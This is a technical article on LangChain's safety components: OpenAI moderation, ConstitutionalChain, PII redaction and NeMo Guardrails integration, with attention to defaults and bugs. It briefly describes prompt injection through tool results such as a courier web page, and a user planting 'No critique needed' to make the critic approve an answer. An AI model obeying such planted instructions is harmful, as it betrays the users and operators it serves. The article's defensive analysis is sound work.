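# Safety components in LangChain: moderation, ConstitutionalChain, guardrails and PII redaction

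## LangChain's building blocks and its OpenAI moderation checks

LangChain is an open-source framework for building applications on large language models, with versions in Python and JavaScript. It gives developers a common way to call models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. It also has code for related steps, such as filling in a prompt, running a search, or passing one step's result to the next. Runkle (2025), in *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones*, put downloads of LangChain and its companion runtime LangGraph at 90 million a month. Since its first months, LangChain has included optional components that check or rewrite text for safety. Developers call such a component a guardrail when it sits outside the main model and blocks, changes or flags the model's input, output or use of tools.

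### Chains, runnables, agents and middleware

The oldest unit in LangChain is the chain, a fixed sequence of steps such as a prompt, a model call and a check. Later versions gave all components a shared interface, the runnable, so developers can join them with the "|" operator. For example, `prompt | model` fills in a prompt and sends it to a model, and `prompt | model | check` adds a check at the end.

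An agent's sequence of steps is not fixed in advance. Runkle describes a loop in which the program sends a request to the model, and the model replies with either a final answer, which ends the run, or calls to tools. If the model calls tools, the program runs them, adds their results to the conversation and sends the model another request. Middleware is code that LangChain runs at set points in this loop, such as just before or after each model call.

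In a support assistant for an online shop, the program puts a customer's message into a prompt and the model writes a reply. A check can run on the message before it reaches the model, or on the reply before it reaches the customer. If the assistant can also look up orders on a courier's website, the text of that web page becomes part of the model's input, so a check can run on this tool result too. The first check catches abusive messages from customers, the second catches abusive replies from the model, and the third catches abusive notes in the courier's records.

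LangChain puts no content check at any of these places by default. Runkle's introductory example, an agent that reports the weather, has a model, a tool and a prompt, but no content check. In *Guardrails*, LangChain's current guide to the subject, the developer adds each check by hand to a list of middleware, and they run in that order.

LangChain added its moderation chain in December 2022. Its *Changelog* dates version 1.0 of the Python package to October 20, 2025, two days before Runkle's announcement. That release rebuilt the main package around the agent loop and moved older functionality into a separate package, langchain-classic. The release included middleware for redacting personal data, but middleware for OpenAI moderation followed only in version 1.1.0 on November 25. LangChain's current reference still lists the old chain on its *OpenAIModerationChain* page, and existing code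 mainly needs a new import path (`langchain_classic.chains`). LangChain's description of langchain-classic advises most developers to use the main package instead.

### OpenAIModerationChain, step by step

Chase (2022), in *add moderation chain*, contributed the component as pull request 299 (a proposed change to the shared code), dated December 10, 2022. Harrison Chase is LangChain's creator. The component itself is 82 lines long, and it works like this:

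1. When the developer creates the chain, it looks for an OpenAI key and loads OpenAI's Python package.
2. When the application runs the chain, it takes one piece of text and sends it to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classification service that returns harm categories, a score for each, and an overall flag.
3. The chain reads the overall flag, which is either true or false.
4. If the flag is false, the chain returns the text unchanged.
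5. If the flag is true, the chain returns a fixed sentence in place of the text: "Text was found that violates OpenAI's content policy." If the developer has set `error=True`, it raises an exception with the same sentence, and the application has to deal with it.

In this first version, the class has a `model_name` setting for choosing the moderation model, but it has no effect because the code does not pass it to OpenAI. The code also does not catch failed requests. If OpenAI's service is down, the chain stops with an error and no unchecked text gets through. This is the safer way to fail, but an application that must stay up has to plan for it.

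Chase's accompanying notebook demonstrates the chain with a game of "repeat after me". In the prompt, Person 2 repeats Person 1's greeting and then a question about how the day is going. Person 1 then says "I will kill you", and the model has to supply Person 2's line. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model of that period, repeated the threat. Chase then joined the model step and the moderation step into one sequence and ran the same prompt. The model repeated the threat again, but the endpoint flagged it and the sequence returned the fixed warning.

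The example works, but the moderation step came after the model, so the prompt, which already contained the threat, reached the model unscreened. This hardly matters in a game of repetition, but if a user's message can trigger an expensive or consequential step, the developer needs a second check before the model.

The same chain can also be placed before a model call. With the default settings, it replaces a flagged message with the sentence about OpenAI's content policy, and the model receives and replies to that sentence as if the user had typed it. The warning is an ordinary string that later steps can't distinguish from normal text, so a translation step would translate it and a database step would store it. According to Chase's notebook, there is no single best way to handle harmful text, and the choice depends on the application. Still, `error=True` is the better setting for anything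 longer than a two-step demonstration, because an exception stops the steps that follow unless the developer decides otherwise.

The chain passes the endpoint's full result to an internal method, `_moderate`, which uses only the flag, so the scores go unused by default. A developer who wants to treat sexual content more strictly than violence, for example, must write a subclass that replaces this method. The notebook shows how to write one, but its example changes only the wording of the warning, which then quotes the offending text in full.

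The JavaScript version returned more detail. In an example on LangChain's *OpenAIModerationChain* page for JavaScript, the chain returns the detailed moderation results with the text, and the application rejects anything that scores above 0.01 for threatening harassment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The example also sets the option that throws an error on flagged text, so the threshold catches messages that OpenAI did not flag.

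When developers join components with "|", the moderation step can return the flagged text along with its warning. In an example from LangChain's *Moderation chain*, the documentation page for version 0.1, the prompt is "repeat after me", the user's text is "you are stupid", and the model repeats it. When the page adds the moderation step, the result is a dictionary with the usual warning under "output" and the text that the endpoint flagged, "You are stupid", under "input".

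The cause is how LangChain's chains return results. Chase's 2022 examples either used the `run` method, which returns only the output, or explicitly asked for outputs only. The newer `invoke` method returns the chain's inputs along with its outputs, and when a check is placed after a model, its input is the model's answer. An application that displays only the "output" entry avoids the problem, but one that prints the whole result, logs it, or sends it to a web page exposes the text that the check was meant to withhold. The page shows this result without comment.

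### Breakage and repair

The chain depended on `openai.Moderation`, which OpenAI removed from its Python package in version 1.0. *LangChain-14 Moderation OpenAI提供的功能*, a Chinese-language tutorial, reports that the official "you are stupid" example failed with an error saying that `openai.Moderation` "is no longer supported in openai>=1.0.0". The author worked around this by installing an older version of the package.

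*Fix broken OpenAIModerationChain and implement async*, a change contributed to LangChain, repaired the moderation chain. It cites two open issues and notes that the documentation page on moderation was also broken. The change also added asynchronous calls, because the 2022 code could only make blocking ones. Asynchronous code lets a program do other work while it waits for a reply over the network, and a web service with many simultaneous users usually needs it.

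The repair later broke, and a contributor reported in LangChain's *fix moderation chain init* that the chain crashed when their team moved from LangChain 0.1 to 0.2. The chain computed a true-or-false value during set-up, but the code that ran afterwards looked for it where it had never been stored. That code found a leftover object instead, which Python treated as true when the right answer was false. The value is very probably `openai_pre_1_0`, a field in the later source code reproduced in Supermodel Tools' *moderation.py*. Its name suggests that it records whether the old OpenAI package is installed. The contributor fixed the problem with a single assignment, but added, "I'm not sure it's the right way".

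These faults raised errors and stopped the application, so none of them let harmful text through unnoticed. But a developer whose safety check crashes must downgrade a package, write a replacement or remove the check, and removing it is the quickest option. Chase's original change included the component, an entry in the list of chains and the notebook, but no automated test. A test run against the new OpenAI package would have caught the first fault immediately.

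### OpenAIModerationMiddleware

The newer component does the same job inside an agent. LangChain's *OpenAI middleware integration* page describes three stages at which it can send text to the moderation endpoint:

| Stage | Setting | When the check runs | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | `check_input` | before the model call | on |
| Model output | `check_output` | after the model call | on |
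| Tool results | `check_tool_results` | before the model call | off |

A developer who adds the middleware with its default settings gets a check on both the model's input and its output, which removes the most common mistake with the old chain. LangChain announced it as "a consistent safety layer for agent interactions", covering user input, model responses and content that tools return, but checking tool content requires a setting that is easy to overlook. Without it, the middleware in the shop example would check the customer's message and the assistant's reply, but the courier's web page would reach the model unchecked. The output check may still catch offensive text that the model repeats from the page, but it will not help if the page's content changes what the agent does next.

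A developer also chooses what happens when the endpoint flags something. The default, "end", stops the agent and returns a message in the assistant's voice with an apology, a statement that it can't comply with the request, and the names of the flagged categories. A unit test reproduced by Supermodel Tools, a site that indexes source code, confirms that when a user message is flagged, the middleware jumps to the end of the run and leaves an AI message stating that it was flagged. The standard wording fits a bad request better than it fits a harmless one that drew a flagged answer from the model, because the customer is then told that their "request" was flagged.

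With "error", the middleware raises an exception that is far more informative than the chain's. According to the source code in Supermodel Tools' *openai_moderation.py*, it includes the flagged content, the stage at which the problem arose, and OpenAI's complete result with all the scores. An application can use these to send a case to a human reviewer, for instance, without subclassing.

The third option, "replace", swaps the flagged content for the violation message and lets the agent continue. This is often sensible for tool results, since one offensive search result need not end a long task. For user input, it has the same odd effect as the old chain, because the model receives an apology in place of the user's words unless the developer writes a different message. LangChain's example avoids this with a neutral placeholder saying that content has been removed. Developers can include category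 names, scores and the original content in their own messages, but including the original content deserves some care because it sends the flagged text back out.

Despite these improvements, the middleware still acts on the overall flag. LangChain's *OpenAIModerationMiddleware* reference lists no parameter for setting a score threshold or excluding a category.

The JavaScript version has the same stages, defaults and three behaviours, but its `model` setting means something different. In Python, `model` is the moderation model, by default `omni-moderation-latest`, and the middleware creates its own connection to OpenAI unless the developer supplies one. In JavaScript, `model` is an OpenAI chat model, and the moderation model is set separately as `moderationModel`. LangChain marks `model` as required in JavaScript because the middleware uses the chat model's connection to reach the endpoint.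 Someone who translates a Python configuration line by line will therefore put a moderation model where JavaScript expects a chat model. LangChain's *Function openAIModerationMiddleware* is also inconsistent, as it lists `model` without marking it optional but leaves it out of the first example. JavaScript developers can also use a `moderateContent` option on the OpenAI chat model itself, which LangChain lists among the additions in version 1.2.0.

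### What the endpoint looks for

Both components can only be as good as the service behind them. OpenAI launched its Moderation API in 2022. The current generation dates from September 2024, when OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a classifier based on GPT-4o that accepts images as well as text. It also added two categories for advice on wrongdoing. OpenAI now lists thirteen categories in its developer guide, which fall into six families:

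| Family | Categories | Images? |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | harassment; harassment with threats | no |
| Hate | hate based on traits such as race, religion or disability; the same with threats | no |
| Illicit | advice on illegal acts ("how to shoplift"); the same involving violence or weapons | no |
| Self-harm | depiction or encouragement; a speaker's stated intent; instructions | yes |
| Sexual | sexual content; sexual content involving minors | first only |
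| Violence | depiction of death or injury; the same in graphic detail | yes |

The classifier does not handle audio. If an application sends an image without text, the classifier returns a score of zero for the text-only categories, which a careless developer could mistake for a clean result. According to OpenAI's own figures in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the classifier's accuracy varies a good deal between categories.

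The moderation endpoint covers only one of the five common uses for guardrails listed in LangChain's guide, blocking harmful content. The other four are preventing leaks of personal data, blocking prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model), enforcing business rules, and checking that answers are accurate. A reply that gives away a customer's home address, invents a refund policy or follows orders planted in a web page can pass without a flag if its wording is inoffensive. This weakens the case for switching on `check_tool_results` as a defence against hijacking. The option will find abuse in a tool's output, but an instruction to forward the customer's file to a stranger does not, as such, fall into any of the thirteen categories.

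The categories also cover content that developers may want to allow. Violence includes depictions of violence, and OpenAI's example is a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8. A history tutor or a tool for crime novelists would often trigger this category. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject. It tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

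LangChain blocks flagged messages by default, which can go badly wrong with the self-harm categories. One of these covers speakers who say that they are hurting themselves or intend to. Suppose a distressed customer writes this to the shop's assistant, and the endpoint flags it. With the standard settings, the agent stops before the message reaches the model, and the customer receives an apology, a statement that the assistant can't comply, and the name of a category. Most developers would want the customer to get a helpline number or a human being instead. They can build this by choosing "error" and handling the category separately, but they have to anticipate the case themselves.

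OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and says that rules based on particular scores may need recalibration. The middleware's default model name ends in "latest" and follows those upgrades. Developers who want to choose when to retest can use the dated version, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, instead.

OpenAI has made part of the wrapper's work unnecessary for its own models. A developer can now ask for moderation in the same request that generates the text, and the response includes results for both the input and the output. The check covers the arguments of tool calls and the tools' results where they appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names or descriptions. It doesn't stop the model from answering or block the output, so the application must check the results before it shows anything. If the moderation step fails, the response contains an error message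 instead of scores, and an application that doesn't look for the error may treat unchecked text as safe. When the application streams its answer, the scores arrive only after the text is complete. LangChain's output check also runs after the model call, so in both cases a user may have read the whole streamed answer before the results are available.

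## ConstitutionalChain: critique and revision against written principles

When OpenAI's moderation service flags a reply, the application can send the user only a warning or an error. LangChain's ConstitutionalChain instead tries to repair the reply by having a language model criticise it and then write a better version. The developer writes the standards in ordinary English, so they can cover things that OpenAI's thirteen categories leave out, such as whether an answer suits young children or states its assumptions.

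### A training method turned into a run-time step

The idea comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes how to train a harmless assistant without human labels identifying harmful outputs. People supply only a list of principles, the "constitution", and AI models do the rest of the supervision in two phases.

In the first phase, a model answers prompts, criticises its own answers and revises them. Anthropic then fine-tunes the original model on the revised answers, so that it gives such answers at the first attempt. In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which of each pair is better. Anthropic uses these judgments to train a preference model, whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant responds to harmful requests by explaining its objections. It needs no critique step when it talks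 to users, because the critiques happened during training.

ConstitutionalChain uses only the critique and revision steps from the first phase. According to *Commit Graph*, a copy of LangChain's change history, a contributor with the username CG80499 added it on February 18, 2023, in pull request 1147. The chain runs both steps on every answer while the user waits, and it doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This suits developers who rent a model and can't retrain it, and it lets them change a principle whenever they like. But the model doesn't learn from the corrections, so it can repeat a bad answer, and the developer pays to correct it each time.

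### The algorithm and its prompts

The developer gives ConstitutionalChain an existing chain that writes answers, a model for the critiques and revisions, and a list of constitutional principles. Each principle is a pair of instructions, one asking for a critique and the other for a revision. The chain then works like this:

1. The existing chain writes an initial answer.
2. ConstitutionalChain takes the first principle and sends the model the original prompt, the answer and the critique request.
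3. The model writes a critique. The instructions in LangChain's *CRITIQUE_PROMPT* tell it to finish with either "No critique needed." or "Critique needed."
4. If the critique contains "No critique needed", the chain keeps the answer and moves on to the next principle.
5. Otherwise, the chain sends the model the critique and the revision request as well, and the revised answer replaces the old one.
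6. The chain repeats this for each remaining principle, always working on the latest version, and returns the last one.

A developer can also ask for the intermediate steps, which help show why an answer changed. The result then includes the unrevised answer, which can leak in the same way as the flagged text in the moderation chain's `invoke` results.

Both prompts are few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples for the model to imitate. LangChain's *examples* page lists four. In the first, someone asks for help burning down a house for the insurance money. The second is about sexual consent, and the third is an explanation of Mercury's orbit that confidently states several errors. The fourth rewrites a sentence in the style of Master Yoda from *Star Wars*. Only the Yoda example ends with "No critique needed"; the other three show answers that need revision.

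### The 54 built-in principles

Developers can write their own principles or pick from the 54 in LangChain's *PRINCIPLES* list. According to LangChain's *constitutional_ai* page, 16 of these come from Anthropic's paper, and LangChain adapted the other 38, whose names begin with "uo", from *Unified Objectives*, a 2023 document by Samwald and colleagues.

| Group | Number | What the principles ask about |
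|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paper | 16 | harm, bias, crime, suitability for children, empathy |
| `uo-assumptions` | 3 | assumptions, viewpoints, impartiality |
| `uo-reasoning` | 9 | logic, definitions, confidence, use of tools |
| `uo-evidence` | 5 | accuracy, relevance, references |
| `uo-security` | 4 | bad requests, honesty, obfuscated content |
| `uo-ethics` | 6 | consequences, privacy, plagiarism, evasiveness |
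| `uo-utility` | 8 | helpfulness, clarity, formatting, new insights |
| `uo-implications` | 3 | consequences and next steps |

Many of these principles are poorly suited to ordinary applications. Anthropic applied them to prompts written to provoke harmful answers, where it makes sense to assume that something is wrong. Under `harmful5`, for example, the model must give the strongest argument that the last response was harmful in some way. A capable model can find some argument against almost any answer, so this wording makes it less likely to reply "No critique needed". Most answers in an ordinary application are harmless, so such a principle encourages pointless rewriting. The Yoda example avoids this problem by starting its critique request with "Only if applicable", which is a good habit for developers who write their own principles.

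Some of the `uo` principles call for work that the chain can't do. For example, `uo-evidence-5` requires the model to check that a cited source contains the evidence. The chain has no step that opens the source, so unless the prompt includes the source's text, the model can only guess based on its training data.

### Kittens and Master Yoda

The main demonstration in LangChain's *Constitutional chain* guide starts with a prompt telling the model that it is evil and must give only evil answers. When the user asks how to steal kittens, the model recommends breaking into a pet store at night.

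LangChain then applies two principles. The first is that the model should talk only about ethical and legal things. The model criticizes the break-in and revises the answer to direct the user to an animal shelter or a pet store. For the second principle, the model must identify how the answer differs from Yoda's style, and the final version begins, "Steal kittens, illegal and wrong it is."

The final answer is fine, but in the second critique the model ignored Yoda's style and criticized the answer for not reflecting the "evil intent" of the question and not encouraging illegal behaviour. This is probably because the critique prompt includes the application's original prompt, which in this case contains an instruction to be evil. The model then followed the revision request, which was to use Yoda's style, instead of the critique. If it had followed the critique, applying the second principle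 would have undone the effect of the first.

The Yoda sentence proves little, because the fourth worked example in the prompts is also a refusal to help steal kittens, rewritten in Yoda's voice. The model's answer matches that example word for word, except that it has "wrong" instead of "unethical" and one fewer "hmm".

LangChain's *Self-Critique Chain with Constitutional AI*, an earlier version of the demonstration, is more convincing because its critique discusses Yoda's inverted syntax and the model wrote a different sentence, "Stealing kittens is not the path of wisdom." Its critiques lack the "Critique needed" marker, so the early chain apparently revised every answer under every principle. The newer guide includes a run in which the first answer already refuses to help, and the chain correctly leaves it unchanged.

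### Cost

The number of model calls follows from the algorithm. The initial answer takes one call, and each of the *n* principles takes one more for its critique. If *k* of the critiques find a fault, the chain makes *k* further calls for revisions:

calls = 1 + *n* + *k*, where *k* is between 0 and *n*

With *n* principles, the chain therefore makes between 1 + *n* and 1 + 2*n* calls per answer. The kitten example, with two principles and two revisions, took five. An online shop whose assistant uses five principles would need between 6 and 11 calls for each reply. A developer who calls `get_principles()` without naming any principles gets all 54, so each answer takes between 55 and 109 calls.

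Each critique depends on the latest version of the answer, so the chain can't run its steps in parallel, and the delay grows with the number of principles. Every critique and revision call also includes the four worked examples, which add several hundred words to the prompt. The application must either wait for the chain to apply the last principle or show the user unrevised text.

### Where the method fails

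LangChain's JavaScript guide, *Self-critique chain with constitutional AI*, says the chain "ensures" that a model's output adheres to the principles. The algorithm can't ensure this, because no step checks the final revision. The chain critiques an answer against a principle, rewrites it and moves on without checking whether the rewrite fixed the problem. *LLM self critique for task oriented text generation*, a Cambridge dissertation, describes a stricter loop that approves a text only once the critic finds every principle satisfied, unless the author chooses to stop it earlier. This loop requires more calls and may never finish, but it checks the final revision before approving it.

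The order of the principles matters for the same reason. If `illegal` comes first and `uo-ethics-6`, which discourages unnecessary evasiveness, comes second, the first revision may turn a dangerous answer into a refusal, and the second may then restore some of the dangerous detail to make the answer less evasive. Developers should put the most important principle last so that no later revision can undo its changes.

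A revision can also break instructions in the original prompt. In another of LangChain's demonstrations, the prompt requires a one-word answer to whether someone should eat Oreos, and the model answers "Yes". Under the principle `uo-implications-1`, a response should cover all the relevant consequences, so the revision is a paragraph about sugar, fat and dietary restrictions. A reader might prefer that, but a program that accepts only "yes" or "no" would fail on it.

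In LangChain's demonstrations, the same model writes, criticises and revises the answer. If it lacks the information to recognise a false claim, it may miss the error in its critique too. The interface allows a different model for the critique and revision, so a developer who uses a cheap model for answers could use a stronger one to check them. This would help with gaps in knowledge, but the critique model still receives the user's message, which can include a request to approve whatever comes next.

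The chain also has to extract the verdict from free text. If the model writes "the answer is fine as it stands", the expected phrase is missing and the chain presumably runs an unnecessary revision. Skipping a needed revision is more serious, and this may happen if a critique merely quotes "No critique needed", perhaps because the user planted the phrase.

Vague principles can also lead to revisions that change little. LangChain's migration guide, which survives in a Chinese copy titled *从 ConstitutionalChain 迁移*, uses the critique request "Tell if this answer is good" and the revision request "Give a better answer". The example question is about the meaning of life. According to the critique, the answer is good but could have mentioned how complex the subject is, and it needs revision. The revised answer makes much the same points.

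In a second run in that guide, using the newer code, the model had to give the meaning of life in ten words or fewer. It answered "Finding purpose, connection, and joy in our experiences and relationships", which is exactly ten words. The critic, GPT-4o mini, wrongly judged this to be over the limit, and the model replaced it with a shorter, blander answer. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models are much less likely to miscount, but it is still better to check a word limit with one line of ordinary code.

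*Constitutional AI*, a tutorial notebook that shares its title with Anthropic's paper, recommends precise rules because a model can approve any answer under a rule like "be helpful". In the notebook's test run, the critic passed the answer on only one of four rules after two rounds of revision. One failure was for exceeding 200 words, but the notebook gives the final answer's length as 655 characters, or roughly 100 words. The critic either miscounted here too or was judging an earlier draft.

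### Evidence on self-critique

Anthropic's paper partly supports the method. When successive revisions were scored by preference models trained on human judgments, answers became more harmless but less helpful with each revision. Compared with revising directly, writing a critique first improved the results for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

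These results are from 2022 and concern prompts designed to provoke harm, so they provide little evidence about an application where most first answers are acceptable. The critique must also determine whether to revise at all, which matters more there. Spotting a bad answer is a different skill from giving useful feedback on one, and tests of self-critique often use an outside check to identify the bad answers. ConstitutionalChain has no such check, and its critique prompt doesn't ask the model to go through the answer step by step before reaching a verdict.

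Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* reports that the largest dialogue models could learn broadly harmless behaviour from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". This doesn't show that such a vague principle will work in ConstitutionalChain. The researchers used it in training, where a model learns from many judgments and a few bad ones do limited damage. In ConstitutionalChain, a single bad judgment can spoil the answer the user receives.

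LangChain's guide shows seven example runs of the chain, six about kittens and one about Oreos. These show how the chain works, but not how often it repairs bad answers or damages good ones. Developers who want to rely on it should measure both rates on their application's own traffic and compare the chain with putting the principles in the original prompt, which needs no extra model calls.

### Deprecation and the LangGraph replacement

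LangChain deprecated `ConstitutionalChain` in version 0.2.13, and an older edition of LangChain's *ConstitutionalChain* reference said it would be removed in version 1.0. The class is gone from the main package but remains available in `langchain-classic`. LangChain's *How to migrate from v0.0 chains* describes such chains as still supported but not recommended for new development. The example in the current edition of the *ConstitutionalChain* reference fails as printed because it stores the model as `llmodelm` but then refers to it as `model`. The error probably came from a faulty attempt to replace "llm" with "model" throughout.

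The replacement is sample LangGraph code that developers copy and maintain themselves. It follows the same loop but uses structured output, so the model fills in named fields instead of writing free text. One field, `critique_needed`, is true or false, and the other holds the critique. The code checks the first field instead of searching the critique for a phrase. LangGraph can also stream each step and save the conversation's state. The sample makes the same number of model calls as before, and one principle can still undo another. It imports the old prompts but never uses them, so the model no longer sees the four worked examples.

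The sample code also appears to have a flaw. Its revision prompt tells the model to return "No revisions needed" if the critique contains nothing worth changing, but the next line of code, `response = revision`, stores whatever the model returned as the new answer without checking for that phrase. If the critic sets `critique_needed` to true but writes only mild praise, and the model follows the revision prompt, "No revisions needed" replaces the good answer. The next principle is then applied to those words, or, if there is no next principle, the user receives them as the reply.

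This failure is inferred from the code, not recorded, and it requires the two steps to disagree. They easily could, since the critique of the first meaning-of-life answer described it as good but still called for a revision. The old chain's revision prompt contains the same instruction, so the problem may be older than the replacement. A developer can fix it by adding a true-or-false field to the revision step too and keeping the previous answer whenever that field is false. The sample already saves the initial answer separately, but falling back to it would lose any worthwhile changes made under earlier principles.

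## PII redaction, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI

An application that must keep customers' personally identifiable information (PII) from a model provider has to remove it before the model call. ConstitutionalChain can't do this because it critiques an answer only after the model has received the user's message, and OpenAI's moderation categories don't cover personal data. LangChain first offered tools that replace PII with invented details, and later added middleware that redacts it. Two outside libraries, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, also connect to LangChain and cover a wider range of checks.

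### The Presidio anonymizers

`PresidioAnonymizer` replaces a real name with a plausible fake one, so the sentence still makes sense. Ordinary encryption is unsuitable because the model couldn't understand the encrypted text, according to LangChain's *Data anonymization with Microsoft Presidio*. `PresidioAnonymizer` uses Microsoft Presidio to find personal details and a library called Faker to generate the replacements. Presidio finds some details by their format, but for people, places and organisations it uses a trained language model, which LangChain says handles only English by default.

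This first anonymizer doesn't record which fake value replaced which real one. In an example from LangChain's source code, it replaces John Doe with Noah Rhodes the first time and Brett Russell the second. That is good enough for cleaning a log, but if the model writes a letter to Noah Rhodes, the application can't put the real name back.

`PresidioReversibleAnonymizer`, which LangChain added in September 2023, keeps a table that maps fake values to real ones. The example in LangChain's *Reversible data anonymization with Microsoft Presidio* is a notice about Slim Shady's lost wallet. The anonymizer replaces the name, phone number, email address and card number, the model rewrites the notice as a formal email, and the anonymizer restores the real details. The fake name didn't match the pronoun, so the model's draft reads "Monique Turner has recently misplaced his wallet". Restoring the name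 fixes this sentence, but a fake name could change the answer in a task where a person's gender or nationality matters.

By default, the anonymizer restores an original value only when the model's output contains an exact match for the fake one. If it has replaced "Slim Shady" with "Maria Lynch" and the model writes "Dear Maria", it leaves "Maria" in place. LangChain also offers fuzzy matching, which recognises variants such as "Maria K. Lynch" or a phone number with added dashes, but may also replace text that merely resembles a fake value.

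The table is itself a collection of personal data. It grows with each new text, and developers can save it as a JSON or YAML file that contains the real values in plain text. A web service should use a separate anonymizer for each conversation, or all its customers' details will end up in one table.

Both anonymizers belong to `langchain-experimental`, a package that LangChain is retiring. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, lists the package's repository as archived and no longer maintained, with the last change on May 22, 2026. Presidio is a separate project, so developers can still call it directly.

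### PIIMiddleware

LangChain's current tool runs inside the agent loop. Each instance of `PIIMiddleware` handles one type of data. The five built-in types are email addresses, card numbers, IP addresses, MAC addresses (which identify network hardware) and URLs. The developer chooses one of four strategies:

| Strategy | Effect | Result for john.doe@example.com |
|---|---|---|
| `redact` (default) | replaces the value with a label | `[REDACTED_EMAIL]` |
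| `mask` | hides part of the value | `john.doe@****.com` |
| `hash` | replaces the value with a code computed from it | a code such as `<email_hash:a1b2c3d4>` |
| `block` | raises an exception | none, because the run stops |

Masking is a poor choice for email addresses. Supermodel's *_apply_mask_strategy()* hides most of the domain but leaves everything before the @, which is often the person's name. Hashing always gives the same code for the same address, so an analyst can follow one customer through the logs without seeing who it is. But anyone who knows the hash function and suspects a particular address can hash it and compare the codes.

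LangChain's guide demonstrates the middleware with the message "My email is john.doe@example.com and card is 5105-1051-0510-5100". The agent has three instances of it: one redacts email addresses, one masks card numbers and one blocks API keys.

The first instance replaces the email address with `[REDACTED_EMAIL]`. For the card, Supermodel's `detect_credit_card()` looks for 16 digits in four groups of four, with or without a space or hyphen between groups. It then applies the Luhn checksum, a standard test for mistyped card numbers. Starting from the right, `_passes_luhn()` doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A valid number gives a total divisible by 10.

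| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 5105 | 1051 | 0510 | 5100 | |
| After doubling | 1105 | 2011 | 0520 | 1100 | |
| Sum of digits | 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 20 |

The total is 20, so the number passes and the middleware masks it. The text contains no API key, so the third instance changes nothing, and the model receives "My email is [REDACTED_EMAIL] and card is ****-****-****-5100".

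The checksum keeps about nine in ten random 16-digit numbers, such as order numbers, from being mistaken for cards. But if the customer mistypes the last digit as 1, the total is 21 and the middleware leaves the whole number, including 15 correct digits, in the message. It also misses American Express cards, which have only 15 digits.

Redaction has a drawback in this example too. The agent has a tool for sending email, but the model receives only `[REDACTED_EMAIL]`, so it can't pass the customer's address to the tool.

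The built-in types don't include names, postal addresses or phone numbers, so a developer has to supply a custom detector to catch them. The detector is either a text pattern or a function that returns the matches and their positions. A pattern works well for an API key with a fixed format, but not for names. A function could pass the text to Presidio to recognise names, as the old anonymizers did, but within middleware that LangChain still maintains.

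The defaults leave larger gaps. According to LangChain's *PIIMiddleware*, the middleware checks only user messages by default, with `apply_to_output` and `apply_to_tool_results` both off. In the online shop, it would redact an email address the customer typed. But if the assistant then looked up the order, the address in the record would reach the model unredacted, and the model could repeat it in its reply. For an agent that reads customer records, `apply_to_tool_results` may matter more than the input check, because the records usually contain more personal data than the messages.

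### Redacting streamed text

Redaction after the model call, like the moderation middleware's output check, comes too late for streamed answers. Since version 1.3.2, turning on `apply_to_output` therefore also redacts the stream.

Detection is difficult because text arrives in fragments. If one fragment ends with "john.doe@exam" and the next begins with "ple.com", neither contains a complete email address. The middleware therefore holds back the last 128 characters of each block of text and runs the detector on them together with each new fragment. It releases the held text as more arrives or when the block ends. As a result, an answer shorter than 128 characters appears all at once.

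If a match is longer than 128 characters, its beginning can be sent before its end arrives. LangChain tells developers to keep custom detectors' matches within this limit. Private encryption keys are often hundreds of characters long, so a detector that matches the whole key could let part of it through. Blocking on the key's standard opening line, which is much shorter, should avoid the problem.

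The edits listed in CodSpeed's *feat(langchain): redact streamed PII in flight on PIIMiddleware* suggest that it is hard to redact PII on every path. An early draft apparently released text at spaces, which would have split a card number written in four groups. Later edits fixed a bypass of the `block` strategy and extended redaction to tool-call arguments.

The stream filter also redacts tool outputs, but only in the copy streamed to the user. The stored conversation keeps the original, and the model receives it unless `apply_to_tool_results` is on. A developer who tests the agent by watching its stream may see `[REDACTED_EMAIL]` and wrongly conclude that the model never received the address.

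### Restoring values for tools

In JavaScript, LangChain's *piiMiddleware* has the same five types and four strategies. LangChain also built a second JavaScript component for agents whose tools need the real values. LangChain's *piiRedactionMiddleware* illustrates it with a US social security number:

1. The user writes "Look up SSN 123-45-6789".
2. The middleware replaces the number with a marker, `[REDACTED_SSN_abc123]`, and records which number the marker stands for.
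3. The model reads the marker and puts it in a call to the lookup tool.
4. The middleware puts the real number back before the tool runs.

This solves the problem with the email tool, since the model can send a message to an address it never sees. But the developer has to write all the patterns, and the model has to copy each marker exactly. The documented pattern for finding markers also allows only letters and underscores in a rule's name, so the middleware wouldn't restore markers from a rule called `ipv4`.

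The component protects data only from the model provider. LangChain warns that PII may remain in saved agent state, network traffic between the user and the application, logs and traces, tools' arguments and results, and the final answer. Some of this exposure is by design, because the middleware puts the real values back into the conversation after each model call. LangChain has deprecated the component but not `piiMiddleware`.

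### NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source library from NVIDIA whose checks and rules are called rails. Input rails check what the user writes, output rails check what the model answers, and dialog rails steer the conversation. Developers set up rails in configuration files and can write conversation flows in a small language called Colang. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* lists uses that include checking facts in answers drawn from documents and keeping an assistant on topic.

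NVIDIA's *LangChain Integration* describes three ways to connect NeMo Guardrails to LangChain. The first is `RunnableRails`. Writing `guardrails | chain` wraps the whole chain, so rails can run both before and after it. Developers can also wrap only the model, as in `prompt | (guardrails | model) | output_parser`, where the parentheses determine what the rails surround.

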